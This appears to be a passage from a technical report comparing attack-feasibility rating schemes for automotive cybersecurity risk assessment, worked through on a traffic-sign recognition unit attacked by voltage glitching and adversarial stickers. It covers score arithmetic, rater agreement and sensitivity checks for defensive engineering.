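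E = 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.52.

An E of 1.05 or less means very low feasibility. Physical attacks always get this rating because their E is at most 0.91, even with C at 0.77. The maximum is 2.52 for local attacks, 2.84 for adjacent attacks and 3.89 for network attacks.

Neither method distinguishes an open debug port that exposes a fleet-wide key from a key inside a chip that a laboratory has tested against physical attacks. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on automotive components. All ten succeeded and all needed physical access, so both methods would have rated their feasibility very low. A sample of only successful attacks does not show how many physical attacks deserve that rating, but it does show that a very low rating is not evidence that a component resists attack.

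It is unclear whether the sticker attack's vector is physical, because the attacker touches the sign but never the car. Breier and Hou's method excludes attacks that deceive sensors, which they say need their own interpretation of feasibility.

### What the Common Criteria bands name

Common Criteria uses the same points as the automotive table for everything except elapsed time, which has more steps: 2 points for up to two weeks, 4 for up to a month, then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months. Evaluators may also choose a value between two levels. For example, if an attack needs twenty samples, they can give the window of opportunity a score between 1 and 4. The window can also be rated "none", which means that the attacker can never get enough access, so the attack does not count.

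The finer time steps of the Common Criteria can change a rating considerably in the middle of the scale. An attack that takes an expert six weeks with public information, unlimited access and specialised equipment scores 17 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 27 on the automotive table, which is very low feasibility. With the Common Criteria steps it scores 7 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 17, which would be medium. An engineer who uses the automotive table should check any attack that takes between one and six months against the finer steps.

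The Common Criteria band names describe the attacker that an attack *requires*, which is always one level above the attacker that the product resists. The table shows both, assuming the score is that of the easiest attack that works. VAN.1 to VAN.5 are the levels of vulnerability analysis that a developer can choose for an evaluation.

| Score of easiest successful attack | Attacker required | Strongest attacker resisted | Highest level met | Automotive feasibility for the same score |
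|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None | None | High |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic | VAN.2 | High |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic | VAN.3 | Medium |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate | VAN.4 | Low |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High | VAN.5 | Very low |

Under Common Criteria, for example, a product that claims VAN.5 fails if an attack worth 21 points succeeds against it. The attack requires High potential, so the product resists attackers only up to Moderate potential. A reader who saw "21 points, High" might easily mistake it for a pass. On the automotive scale, the same attack has low feasibility.

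The glitch scores 14 for the first attacker, so exploiting it requires Moderate attack potential. A product with this weakness can meet VAN.3 but not VAN.4. If the first attacker needed only two weeks, the sum would be 12 and the product could meet VAN.2 at most.

The manual isn't entirely consistent about the bottom of the scale. In its worked example, an attacker guesses a pass number of four different digits. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 such numbers, or 5,026 without the 14 that run in sequence. The attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average, which takes about 42 hours at the terminal's limit of 60 an hour. The attack scores 1 because a layman with ordinary tools can do it within days. The manual calls this score too low for a rating, although its table puts 0–9 in the Basic band. The product fails either way. Common Criteria also warns that its point values are "not mathematically proven"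 and may need adjusting for a given technology, and it lets evaluators depart from the calculated rating if an attack depends on an unlikely stroke of luck.

### The smartcard scheme

Smartcard evaluators use the adjusted values in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), version 3.2.1. Each attack gets separate points for identification and exploitation, and the final score is their sum.

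| Factor | Points for identification | Points for exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under 1 hour: 0; under 1 day: 1; under 1 week: 2; under 1 month: 3; over 1 month: 5; over 4 months: 6 | under 1 hour: 0; under 1 day: 3; under 1 week: 4; under 1 month: 6; over 1 month: 8; over 4 months: 10 |
| Expertise | layman: 0; proficient: 2; expert: 5; multiple experts: 7 | layman: 0; proficient: 2; expert: 4; multiple experts: 6 |
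| Knowledge of the target | public: 0; restricted: 2; sensitive: 4; critical: 6; critical+: 9 | public: 0; restricted: 2; sensitive: 3; critical: 5; critical+: not practical |
| Access to the target | under 10 samples: 0; under 30: 1; under 100: 2; over 100: 3 | under 10 samples: 0; under 30: 2; under 100: 4; over 100: 6 |
| Equipment | none: 0; standard: 1; specialised: 3; bespoke: 5; multiple bespoke: 7 | none: 0; standard: 2; specialised: 4; bespoke: 6; multiple bespoke: 8 |
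| Special test samples | public or not needed: 0; restricted: 2; sensitive: 5; critical: 9 | – |

A total of 0–15 earns no rating, 16–20 is Basic, 21–24 Enhanced-Basic, 25–30 Moderate, and 31 or more High. Here the band names the strongest attacker that the product resists. A Basic rating therefore means that the product resists only the weakest rated attackers, whereas a Common Criteria score in the Basic band means that it resists none.

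Card issuers need separate figures for the two phases to manage their risks. The Joint Interpretation Library treats a follower with the complete script as the worst case, because rival criminal groups may not share what they know. Up to a week of work scores 4 points in exploitation but only 2 in identification, so work that every follower must repeat raises a product's score more. If the first attacker extracts a master key that all the cards share, exploitation scores zero. Evaluators stop counting the effort of inventing an attack method after a date that the certification bodies agree on.

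A laboratory testing a chip rarely spends more than three months attacking it, so the level for attacks longer than four months applies only when measurements support extrapolating to that length. The access factor counts samples because physical attacks often destroy them. An attack stops being practical in the exploitation phase at the smaller of 500 samples and n/(1 + (log₁₀ n)³), where n is the number of units the maker will produce. In the identification phase, the limit is the smaller of 2,000 samples and n/(1 + (log₁₀ n)²). With 20,000 units, the limits are 248 samples for exploitation and 1,025 for identification. An attack that is not practical is rated as High resistance.

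The last factor is special samples that the developer lends to the laboratory, for example with some protections switched off or with a known key. An outsider would struggle to get one. The evaluators therefore score the attack twice, once as they performed it, with points for the special sample, and once as an attacker without the sample would have to perform it. They normally use the lower total.

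If we carry over the levels for the voltage glitch, identification scores 3 for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for equipment, a total of 11. Exploitation scores 4, 2 and 4 for the same factors, a total of 10. The combined score is 21, so the product resists Enhanced-Basic attackers.

But the equipment level should not carry over. The smartcard document classes equipment mainly by price, with standard equipment costing up to €10,000 and specialised equipment up to €200,000, and it lists an electrical glitch workstation as standard. The equipment points therefore drop from 3 to 1 and from 4 to 2, the total becomes 9 + 8 = 17, and the product resists only Basic attackers. Breier and Hou class glitching tools as specialised because Common Criteria names power analysis tools as an example of that category, but they also report that voltage-glitching equipment is available from tens of US dollars.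 If we class this equipment as standard on the automotive table too, the first attacker's sum falls from 14 to 10, and feasibility rises from medium to high.

| Method | Equipment rated as | Result for the voltage glitch |
|---|---|---|
| Automotive attack potential, first attacker | Specialised | 14, medium feasibility |
| Automotive attack potential, first attacker | Standard | 10, high feasibility |
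| Automotive attack potential, follower | Specialised | 8, high feasibility |
| Attack vector | – | Very low feasibility |
| CVSS | – | 0.52, very low feasibility |
| Common Criteria | Specialised | 14, requires Moderate |
| Common Criteria | Standard | 10, requires Enhanced-Basic |
| Smartcard scheme | Specialised | 21, resists Enhanced-Basic |
| Smartcard scheme | Standard | 17, resists Basic |

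Common Criteria and the smartcard scheme agree here when they use the same equipment level. A product that resists attacks only up to Enhanced-Basic potential would allow an attack that requires Moderate potential. The results with standard equipment match in the same way.

The two schemes do not agree on every attack. Breier and Hou also rate an electromagnetic pulse that disturbs a chip while it checks its software at start-up. The first attacker is an expert who needs up to six months with specialised equipment, and the follower is an expert who needs up to a week. Common Criteria gives 17 + 6 + 4 = 27, Beyond High, so the product passes at VAN.5. The smartcard scheme gives 13 or 14 for identification, depending on whether the evaluators can justify the level for more than four months, and 12 for exploitation. With a total of 25 or 26, the product resists only Moderate attackers and fails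 at VAN.5. Long development counts for far less on the smartcard table, which gives at most 6 points for time in identification.

The European Union's certification scheme now has its own version, ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). Version 2 builds on version 3.2.1 of the Joint Interpretation Library document and keeps its separate phases and its time and equipment points. The Commission adopted version 1.2 in January 2024. The EU's certification group endorsed version 2 in March 2025, but according to the document's legal notice, the Commission had not yet adopted it. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, lists the same five bands for the EU document. Anyone quoting a smartcard score should state which version of the document was used.

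### From a feasibility grade to a risk value

In a TARA, an engineer rates the feasibility of each attack path but assigns a risk value to each threat scenario, such as "an outsider obtains the model's parameters". Several paths may lead to the same scenario. ISO/SAE 21434 suggests, as an example, using the highest feasibility among those paths. This matches how attackers behave if they know about all the paths and can choose between them.

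Suppose the baseline check finds that the unit's debug port is open. A proficient person could read the memory through it in a day with standard tools, for a score of 0 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 3. The port determines the rating, so making the glitch harder would not change it. Breier and Hou compare paths without using points. One path dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage and needs no higher level on any of the five factors. The engineer can set the dominated path, here the glitch, aside until somebody closes the easier one. She must then reassess it, because it may be the easiest path left.

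Paths that consist of several steps need another rule. Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues present one in *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023), using a railway scheme in which the engineer scores each step for the resources and knowledge it needs. If either of two steps is enough, the higher feasibility counts, and if the attacker needs both, the engineer adds up the points for each factor. In their example, an attacker who wants to guess a password must obtain the password file (resources 1, knowledge 3) and find a guessable password in it (resources 1, knowledge 2). In their table, the steps have feasibilities of 4 and 5 on a scale where 5 is easiest, but the combined path, with resources 2 and knowledge 5, has a feasibility of only 2.

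Adding the knowledge points may overstate the difficulty, because a person who knows enough for the first step already has some of the knowledge needed for the second. Common Criteria and the smartcard scheme instead use the highest expertise level needed on the path, which can understate the difficulty. O'Donoghue describes an attack on the protected area of a phone chip that combined four flaws, each worth 6 to 8 points for identification. On the smartcard table, a flaw that takes an expert just under a week with standard equipment scores 2 + 5 + 1 = 8. Four such flaws in a row take just under a month and score 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, one point more than a single flaw.

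The engineer next rates the impact of the damage on safety, finances, operation and privacy as negligible, moderate, major or severe. A matrix combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. In the example matrix in ISO/SAE 21434, high feasibility gives 5 for severe impact and 4 for major. Very low feasibility gives 2 for severe impact and 1 for major or moderate.

An organisation can use a formula instead:

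R = 1 + I · F,

where I is a number for impact and F a number for feasibility. If both use the values 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 for their four grades, the results are:

| Impact (I) | Very low (F = 0) | Low (F = 1) | Medium (F = 1.5) | High (F = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible (0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate (1) | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Major (1.5) | 1 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Severe (2) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

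The organisation also needs a rounding rule if it wants whole numbers. The formula matches the matrix at high feasibility, but it gives a severe attack with very low feasibility a risk value of 1 instead of 2. F is zero at very low feasibility, so a fatal attack gets the same value as a nuisance. For safety functions, the matrix is the better choice, or the organisation can set F slightly above zero at that level.

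Suppose the theft of the parameters has major impact. The formula gives the glitch a risk value of 3.25 for the first attacker and 4 for the follower, but only 1 if the engineer rates it by attack vector or CVSS. Breier and Hou say that organisations commonly reduce risks of 3 or more. Such an organisation would protect the unit in the first two cases and do nothing in the third, solely because of the choice of method.

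Evidence can change the risk value just as much. In another of Breier and Hou's examples, a supplier provides a test summary for a security chip that holds severe-impact keys. With the summary, they rate an attack by power measurement as needing an expert and up to six months. The score is 17 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 27, which gives very low feasibility and a risk value of 2. Without the summary, they would give no credit for the chip's protection and use the follower's score of 8, for a risk value of 5. A supplier's statement that the chip contains countermeasures would not be enough, because it doesn't show how well they work.

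### Which scheme suits which purpose

The attack-vector method needs only a diagram of the system's connections, so engineers can use it before choosing a chip, and two engineers will usually agree on the rating. CVSS also considers attack complexity, required privileges and user interaction. It takes little extra work, and many security teams already know it. Either method is reasonable for a first sorting of remote attacks, but a low rating from either should not be the reason for dismissing a physical attack.

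The automotive attack-potential table suits a carmaker who has to produce a TARA, because its grades go directly into the risk matrix. It can distinguish an open debug port from a hardened chip, but the engineer has to justify the levels that separate them, and engineers disagree about those levels. Common Criteria is better when a customer wants to know whether a product resists a stated class of attacker, and its finer time steps make it a useful check on the automotive result.

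The smartcard scheme is the most detailed of the five and the only one that requires evaluators to score the first attack and its repetition separately. Its price limits and tool lists settle many arguments about equipment. But O'Donoghue, who chairs a group of attack experts at the industry body GlobalPlatform, complains that evaluators apply it beyond its intended use because few alternatives have gained acceptance. It was designed for cards that contain shared keys, face mainly physical attacks and are hard to update. Connected devices face remote attacks and often receive patches, and the number of samples an attacker can get hardly matters in a network attack.

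For the sign-recognition unit, the automotive table is the natural starting point, with separate scores for the first attacker and the follower, an idea borrowed from the smartcard scheme. The engineer should record the facts behind each sum: the time in days, the skills used, the source of the information, the number of units, and the tools with their prices. These facts are needed to re-score the attack with another table or a later version, because different attacks can have the same sum. Nineteen days, one expert and a €300 glitching device give 14, but so do a single day, a layman, confidential information and bespoke equipment.

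## Checking how far the score depends on raters and arithmetic

Two engineers can rate the same attack on the sign-recognition unit under the same rules and reach different grades. They may disagree about the facts, such as whether the attack takes three weeks or six, or they may agree on the facts but use different point values. Anyone who relies on a score should check for both.

### What adding the points assumes

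The levels of each factor are ordered, but the order doesn't determine how far apart they are, so the designers of a scheme have to choose the points for each level. On the automotive table, an attack scores 3 more points if it needs a proficient person instead of a layman, restricted instead of public information, or a month of work instead of a week. An engineer who adds the points treats these three changes as equally hard for an attacker.

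If xᵢ is the level of factor i and vᵢ the points for that level, the score is

S = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + v₃(x₃) + v₄(x₄) + v₅(x₅).

Adding points across factors ranks attacks correctly only if a point represents the same difficulty on every factor, and if each step on one factor adds the same difficulty whatever the levels of the others. Both conditions are doubtful. As an example against the second, six months may be long enough for a proficient person to learn what an expert knows, but a layman may get nowhere in that time.

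Another set of points can reverse the order of two attacks. HEAVENS, an older automotive method, scores expertise, knowledge, access and equipment from 0 to 3 each and leaves out elapsed time. Compare two attacks that each take up to a week and need only standard tools:

| Attack | Automotive table | HEAVENS |
|---|---|---|
| Layman, strictly confidential information, unlimited access | 12 | 3 |
| Proficient person, restricted information, moderate access | 11 | 4 |

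The layman's attack is rated harder than the other attack on the automotive table but easier under HEAVENS. Both sets of points preserve the order of the levels, so we can't use that order to decide which ranking is right.

Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, checked how often the choice of points changes the grade. They compared HEAVENS with the attack-potential method on all 256 combinations of the four factors the methods share. HEAVENS has no factor for elapsed time, so they set the points for elapsed time to half the sum of the other four. The grades matched in 189 combinations (74%) and differed by one level in the other 67. They found this convincing, but the comparison may overstate the agreement, because deriving elapsed time from the other factors excludes attacks that are simple but very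 slow. No raters took part, and the researchers expect different experts to choose different levels.

A scheme can also give plausible results when one factor is scored backwards. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) rates feasibility from two entries in a public catalogue of attack patterns: how likely the attack is and how much skill it requires. Low, medium and high score 1, 3 and 5, and a sum above 6 means "likely". In an example from ISO/SAE 21434, an attacker floods a car's network with messages and disables the automatic high beam. The scheme gives this attack a risk value of 2, the same as in the standard. But it adds more points for attacks that require more skill, which looks like a mistake because it makes difficult attacks more feasible. The flooding attack has medium likelihood and needs little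 skill, so it scores 3 + 1 = 4. With the skill points reversed, it would score 3 + 5 = 8, and the risk value would be 3.

The points in ISO/SAE 21434 are examples in an annex, and an organisation may use others, so *PSP Framework* (2023) overstates the problem when it criticises the standard for fixed weights that engineers cannot tune to automotive networks. But Röttgermann and colleagues warn that a company cannot justify departing from the standard's methods just by saying they are only recommendations, so many companies will probably keep the example values.

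### Obstacles that nothing can offset

When an engineer adds up the points, ease on one factor makes up for difficulty on another. This is often realistic, since an attacker with better equipment may need less time. But it is unrealistic if one obstacle stops the attack altogether.

Suppose the sign-recognition unit has a test connection that lets anyone replace the model, and the factory permanently disables that connection before the unit ships. With a working connection, a layman could replace the model in an hour with a free tool and public instructions, but nobody can do so on a finished car. An engineer who rates the access as difficult, the highest level on the automotive table, still gets 0 + 0 + 0 + 10 + 0 = 10, which is high feasibility.

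Elapsed time is the only factor that can move an attack out of the high feasibility band by itself. That band extends to 13, and the highest scores for expertise, knowledge of the target, access and equipment are 8, 11, 10 and 9. An attack that takes a month and requires a proficient person, restricted information, moderate access and specialised equipment scores 4 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 18. It is rated medium, although people regularly overcome each of these obstacles.

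In Common Criteria and the smartcard scheme, evaluators mark impossible steps as "none" or "not practical", entries that have no points. They add up the points only if the attacker can meet the demand on every factor.

The automotive table has no such entry, so the engineer has to remove the path from the analysis and record why. Breier and Hou allow this if no attacker in scope could reach the component, trigger the operation at a useful time and use the result. They record the reason as a cybersecurity claim and reopen it if the design changes. For the test connection, the claim would be that the factory disables it in every production variant, and the engineer would check this on finished units. If an attacker could re-enable the connection, that would be another attack path with its own score.

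These entries help only with impossible steps. An attack that needs only one closely guarded document still scores 11, so the engineer should report that obstacle next to the sum.

### Cliffs in the time scale and the bands

The automotive table gives 4 points for an elapsed time of up to a month and 17 for up to six months. The 13-point difference is larger than the maximum score for any other single factor.

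An attack that takes 30 days and needs a proficient person, public information, easy access and specialised equipment scores 4 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 12, so its feasibility is high. If the same attack takes 31 days, it scores 25 and its feasibility skips two grades to very low. Nobody can estimate the length of an attack to the day, yet with severe impact, that one day lowers the risk value in the standard's example matrix from 5 to 2.

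The bands also differ in width, with 14 scores in the high band, 6 in the medium band and 5 in the low band. Changing the access from moderate to difficult adds 6 points, which always changes a medium or low rating but can leave a high rating as it was.

Published copies of the table differ in the points they assign for time. Röttgermann and colleagues give the standard's time scale as 0 points for a week, 1 for a month, 4 for six months, 10 for three years and 19 for ten years, while Breier and Hou give the values used here. An attack that takes an expert six months, with public information, unlimited access and specialised equipment, scores 14 on the first scale and 27 on the second. A score therefore needs to be reported with the points table used to calculate it.

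### One attack with all four ratings

In October 2026, Breier and Hou showed how much the rating of the same component can vary. Their example is an electromagnetic pulse that disturbs a chip while it checks its software. All the attackers are experts with public information and specialised equipment, and those three factors give each attacker 10 points. The attackers differ in how much is already known about the attack and in their access to the unit.

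| Attacker | Elapsed time | Access | Sum | Feasibility | Risk value (major impact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attacker, own unit | up to 6 months: 17 | unlimited: 0 | 27 | Very low | 1 |
| Follower, own unit | up to 1 week: 1 | unlimited: 0 | 11 | High | 4 |
| Follower in a workshop | up to 1 week: 1 | moderate: 4 | 15 | Medium | 3 |
| Follower, stranger's car | up to 1 week: 1 | difficult: 10 | 21 | Low | 2 |

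Three of the four hardware attacks rated in this way changed grade from one attacker to another. The fourth, reading the memory through an open debug port, had high feasibility for every attacker.

The differences are partly reasonable, because it is harder to attack a stranger's car than one's own, and harder to invent an attack than to repeat it. But if an engineer records "low" without saying which attacker the rating assumes, two colleagues can assume different attackers and disagree about the rating even though they agree about the chip.

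Breier and Hou normally rate the follower, so the first row does not apply. The engineer chooses among the other three by taking the widest access that any attacker able to cause the damage would have. If the damage is the theft of secrets that all units share, the attacker can buy a spare unit, and the sum is 11. If the attacker has to alter the victim's own unit, the widest access is probably a workshop's, and the sum is 15. These rules should make ratings more consistent, but Breier and Hou did not measure whether analysts who follow the rules agree.

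### What is known about agreement between raters

Most of the evidence comes from practitioners. *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (Greiner, Massierer and colleagues, 2022) describes the first months of using ISO/SAE 21434 at a company that supplies carmakers directly, and discusses the standard's limits for rating attacks realistically and consistently. According to Breier and Hou, the paper reports that the attack-potential method gives inconsistent results that often don't reflect reality, and that analysts understand window of opportunity in very different ways. Because this is one supplier's experience, it shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

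Raters may score window of opportunity differently because it covers several things, from the number of samples to the risk of being noticed. For the sticker, one rater may think of the minute at the stop sign and choose "easy" (1 point), while another may think of the weeks with a test car and choose "moderate" (4 points).

*WOLVES* (Kamtam, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces this judgement with a simulation of a Bluetooth attack, with one attacker and one target, on two UK motorways. As an invented example, suppose Bluetooth works within 50 metres. An attacker who overtakes the target at a relative speed of 5 metres per second is in range for 20 seconds, while one who follows at the target's speed stays in range for the whole journey. Two engineers who use the same traffic data will get the same answer. But the method estimates the probability of a successful attack, so somebody still has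 to translate that probability into one of the four levels. It also doesn't apply to an attack on a spare unit on a workbench, where there is no traffic to simulate.

Certification laboratories have the same problem. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*, Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro of Italy's national cybersecurity agency tried to predict attack-potential levels from CVSS scores. They used only vulnerabilities that a single evaluator had found, because evaluators might interpret the factors differently. Their best formula gave the right level for 12 of 20 vulnerabilities and was off by two levels for two others. Random guessing among four equally common levels would get about 5 right. A CVSS score is therefore a weak check on an attack-potential rating, even when the same person produces both.

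Controlled studies of how well raters agree on attack potential itself are hard to find. The nearest figures come from *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. Eight people from universities and industry rated 25 threats after two practice examples. They scored each threat on 11 CVSS metrics and ten factors specific to AI agents, from which the researchers derived a severity band. Pairs of raters agreed on the band 92.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 84.6% to 98.0%). The eight raters matched the original rater's band in 111 of 120 ratings.

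The result is encouraging, but it is about severity rather than effort. The questionnaire also told raters which system design to assume, while engineers in a TARA often have to settle such assumptions themselves. Exact agreement can be high by chance, so the study also used statistics that correct for this. For example, if 95% of ratings fall into one band and 5% into another, two people who rate at random in those proportions agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²).

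Two raters can agree on a band but disagree on the factor levels behind it. Suppose two engineers have a 0.8 probability of choosing the same level on each of the five factors, independently across factors. They would agree on all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), but they may still often reach the same band. A company can measure how often its own staff agree on the band and on all five factors by having two people rate the same ten or twenty attacks separately before discussing them.

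### How to make ratings more consistent

Raters can base their ratings on worked examples. *Attack Surface Assessment for Cybersecurity Engineering in the Automotive Domain* (2021) provides a reference vehicle architecture with feasibility ratings for its parts, and Greiner and colleagues propose more examples for the annex of the standard. But raters who copy a bad example will agree on a wrong rating. Breier and Hou criticise an automated method called ThreatSurf because its ready-made rating for extracting firmware or keys by a hardware attack always assumes bespoke equipment and difficult access. Together, these two entries add 17 points to the score, whichever chip is attacked. Breier and Hou also report that equipment for electromagnetic pulses is available from a few hundred US dollars.

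Expert groups can keep examples up to date. Smartcard laboratories have agreed on common points and lists of tools, which leaves less to individual judgement. In *The Proactive Face of Cybersecurity* (2025), Andrukiewicz and Krawiec, who run a Polish test laboratory, call it a non-trivial achievement for a community to agree on shared values. They found no commonly recognised catalogue of attack methods for software products and borrowed the points from a French certification scheme.

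A company can also modify the scales, as Greiner and colleagues propose. An engineer can remove the largest jump in the time score by using the Common Criteria time steps. But a supplier and a carmaker with different scales cannot compare their grades directly, so they also have to exchange the levels.

Developers can challenge a rating as well. In the European Common Criteria scheme, a laboratory evaluates the product and a separate certification body issues the certificate. A developer whose product is about to fail by one point has good reason to question the score and produce evidence. These challenges correct only scores that are too low, because developers have no incentive to argue that an attack on their product is easier than the laboratory thinks. The certification body has to catch scores that are too high, as a carmaker has to when a supplier delivers a rating.

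### A sensitivity check

An engineer can test a rating in a few minutes by moving one factor at a time by one level and looking at the band. The voltage glitch on the sign-recognition unit scores 14 for the first attacker, which is medium:

| Factor and present level | One level easier | One level harder |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time, up to 1 month | 11, high | 27, very low |
| Expertise, expert | 11, high | 16, medium |
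| Knowledge, public | – | 17, medium |
| Window of opportunity, unlimited | – | 15, medium |
| Equipment, specialised | 10, high | 17, medium |

Four of the eight moves change the grade. The follower's rating is much steadier. It starts at 8, and no single move takes it out of the high band.

Only moves that a well-informed colleague might defend should count. If the test records show that the attack took nineteen days, the engineer can rule out both moves on elapsed time. If the glitching device cost €300, a colleague could well call it standard equipment, so the move to that rating stays.

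Changing one factor at a time misses errors that add up, so the engineer should also total the easiest plausible levels, and then the hardest. If the expertise might be proficient or expert and the equipment standard or specialised, the glitch scores between 4 + 3 = 7 and 4 + 6 + 4 = 14. Only the top of this range is medium, so "high" is the safer grade.

The check also shows which piece of evidence carries the rating. Andrukiewicz and Krawiec tested a signing service by sending it fake requests, and needed to show that the test was demanding enough for VAN.5. They scored it at 29:

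- more than a month of work: 7
- multiple experts: 8
- critical knowledge, because the testers had read the source code: 11
- easy access: 1
- specialised software: 2

If the required knowledge were rated one level lower, the Common Criteria points would sum to 25, the lowest score in the top band. If experts in a single field were also enough, the sum would be 23, one band lower. If the source code were public, it would be 18, two bands lower. The rating depends heavily on whether an outsider could find the weakness without the code. As a cross-check, they rated the attack's complexity in CVSS as high, but that metric has only two levels, so it is too coarse to separate scores of 29 and 18.

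When a plausible change to one factor's rating changes the grade, the engineer can look for evidence on that factor, for instance by timing the attack or pricing the equipment. If she can't get any, she should use the grade with the higher feasibility and record the other grade and the factor responsible. She doesn't need to do this if the decision would be the same with either grade. In the standard's example matrix, an attack with moderate impact has a risk value of 2 whether its feasibility is low or medium.

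## Rating an attack on a machine learning component

An engineer rating an attack on the sign-recognition model first has to decide where the attack path ends. Researchers often stop at the model's output for a single camera image, but a TARA needs a path that ends in damage, such as a car driving through a junction without stopping. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks caused more than 70% misdetection in the model but could still fail to change the car's behaviour when the tests included the tracking, planning and control software.

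The simulations in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, which introduced DiffSign, support the same conclusion. The model recognised an older false-sign patch only within about 15 metres, and the simulated car never stopped for it. The model recognised a DiffSign patch from as far as 30 metres, and the car stopped in all ten runs. The engineer should therefore rate the effort of making a whole car react wrongly, which may be more than the effort of fooling the model once.

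### What counts under each factor

| Factor | Evasion | Poisoning | Evidence for a level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Developing, computing and printing the pattern, test drives | Preparing altered data, trial training runs, getting the data in | Dated log of a trial attack |
| Expertise | Adapting a published method or toolkit to the target | Choosing a trigger that survives training and data checks | Background of the people who succeeded, and what help they had |
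| Knowledge | Weights, architecture, training data | Sources of the data, labelling rules, data checks | Access lists, contracts, tests of the chip's read-out protection |
| Window of opportunity | Queries to the unit, minutes at the sign | An account, upload right or job in the data supply | Count of queries and visits, audit of accounts |
| Equipment | Printer, graphics processor | The same, or a computing cluster for trial training | Models and prices of the machines used |

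Computing is only a small part of the **elapsed time**. On one data-centre graphics processor, DiffSign takes 27 minutes to produce a pattern, and two older methods take 47 and 63 minutes. An engineer who counted only those minutes would choose "up to 1 day" for all three. Hamon and Junklewitz, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe the rest of the work in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023). They tried to reproduce GRAPHITE, a published method for computing patches for traffic signs. They had full access to the model and knew both security and machine learning, but still had to fix faults in the published code and look for settings that the GRAPHITE paper did not give.

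In simulated views of the signs, their version worked about as often as the published one (75% against 78%). When they changed the distortions in the simulation, its success rate fell to 55%. They then put a printed patch on a real stop sign in a laboratory, and a small change in camera angle could make the attack fail. They concluded that they had no stable process for producing robust patches. A log like theirs gives only a lower bound on the time that people with similar skills need to make the attack work. To support a particular level, the engineer needs the log of a successful attack.

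Public toolkits can reduce the **expertise** an attack needs, but only if they work on the target without much adaptation. Wang and colleagues tested three published sign-hiding methods, none of which had public code. They had to rebuild all three and consult the original researchers, which is expert work. Hamon and Junklewitz expect standard attack libraries to let people who don't specialise in machine learning carry out attacks. An engineer can check whether a library does this for her unit by giving it to a colleague who knows the product but has never studied adversarial attacks. If he makes a sticker that fools the unit, "proficient" is the right level. If he can only fool the demonstration model that came with the library, she has no reason to lower the rating from "expert".

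For **knowledge**, the weights (the model's parameters), the architecture and the training data may each have a different level. A carmaker might use a well-known network, share its labelling rules with a contractor and let only three people handle the weights. The rating depends on the most closely guarded item that the attack needs. An access list is evidence of how the company guards the weights, but every car of the type contains a copy of them. Breier and Hou rate knowledge as public unless there is evidence that the attacker needs controlled information and cannot recover it from a spare unit. An engineer who wants to rate the weights as strictly confidential therefore needs both an access list and a test showing that the weights cannot be recovered from the chip.

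An attacker might also copy the model without opening the chip. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) describes model stealing, in which the attacker sends the model chosen inputs, observes the outputs and trains a near-identical model on them. How practical this is depends on the **window of opportunity**. Wang and colleagues found that the cars they tested display a speed limit only after passing the sign, so an attacker who can only watch the dashboard gets one answer per drive-past. If each pass takes two minutes, a thousand queries take about 33 hours and ten thousand take about two weeks without a break. An attacker who feeds images directly to a spare unit on a bench can go much faster, but needs the skill and tools to set this up.

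The engineer has to avoid counting the same obstacle under both window of opportunity and elapsed time. If the attacker owns the car, the window is unlimited, and the weeks of driving count as elapsed time. For a sticker attack on a road sign, the window also covers the minutes spent at the sign and the likelihood that somebody will stop the attacker or remove the sticker.

Printing takes little **equipment**. Hamon and Junklewitz used an office printer and ordinary A4 paper, and the DiffSign team printed posters 60 cm square. The computing hardware is harder to rate. Hamon and Junklewitz used two professional graphics processors, and the DiffSign team used one. An attacker can rent such hardware by the hour, which supports a rating of "standard", but a rater who assumes the attacker would buy it may choose "specialised". An attacker who poisons training data may want to train a complete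 model to see whether the altered data have the intended effect. One processor is enough for a small sign detector, but a large driving model may need a cluster.

### The sign sticker under ISO/SAE 21434

The table gives illustrative levels for three ways an attacker could compute a sticker that makes the unit miss a stop sign. In the first column, the attacker needs the model's weights, which the carmaker guards as strictly confidential. In the second, the attacker computes the sticker on a public substitute model and hopes that it also works on the unit. In the third, the attacker buys a spare unit, follows published instructions for a voltage glitch to copy the weights, and then computes the sticker on the real model.

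| Factor | Guarded weights | Public substitute | Weights from a spare unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 month: 4 | up to 1 month: 4 | up to 1 month: 4 |
| Expertise | expert: 6 | expert: 6 | expert: 6 |
| Knowledge | strictly confidential: 11 | public: 0 | public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | easy: 1 | easy: 1 | easy: 1 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | standard: 0 | specialised: 4 |
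| **Sum** | **22 (low)** | **11 (high)** | **15 (medium)** |

The first two columns differ only in the 11 points for knowledge, which is enough to change the attack's feasibility from low to high. The engineer can find out which column applies only by testing whether a sticker that fools the public model also fools the unit.

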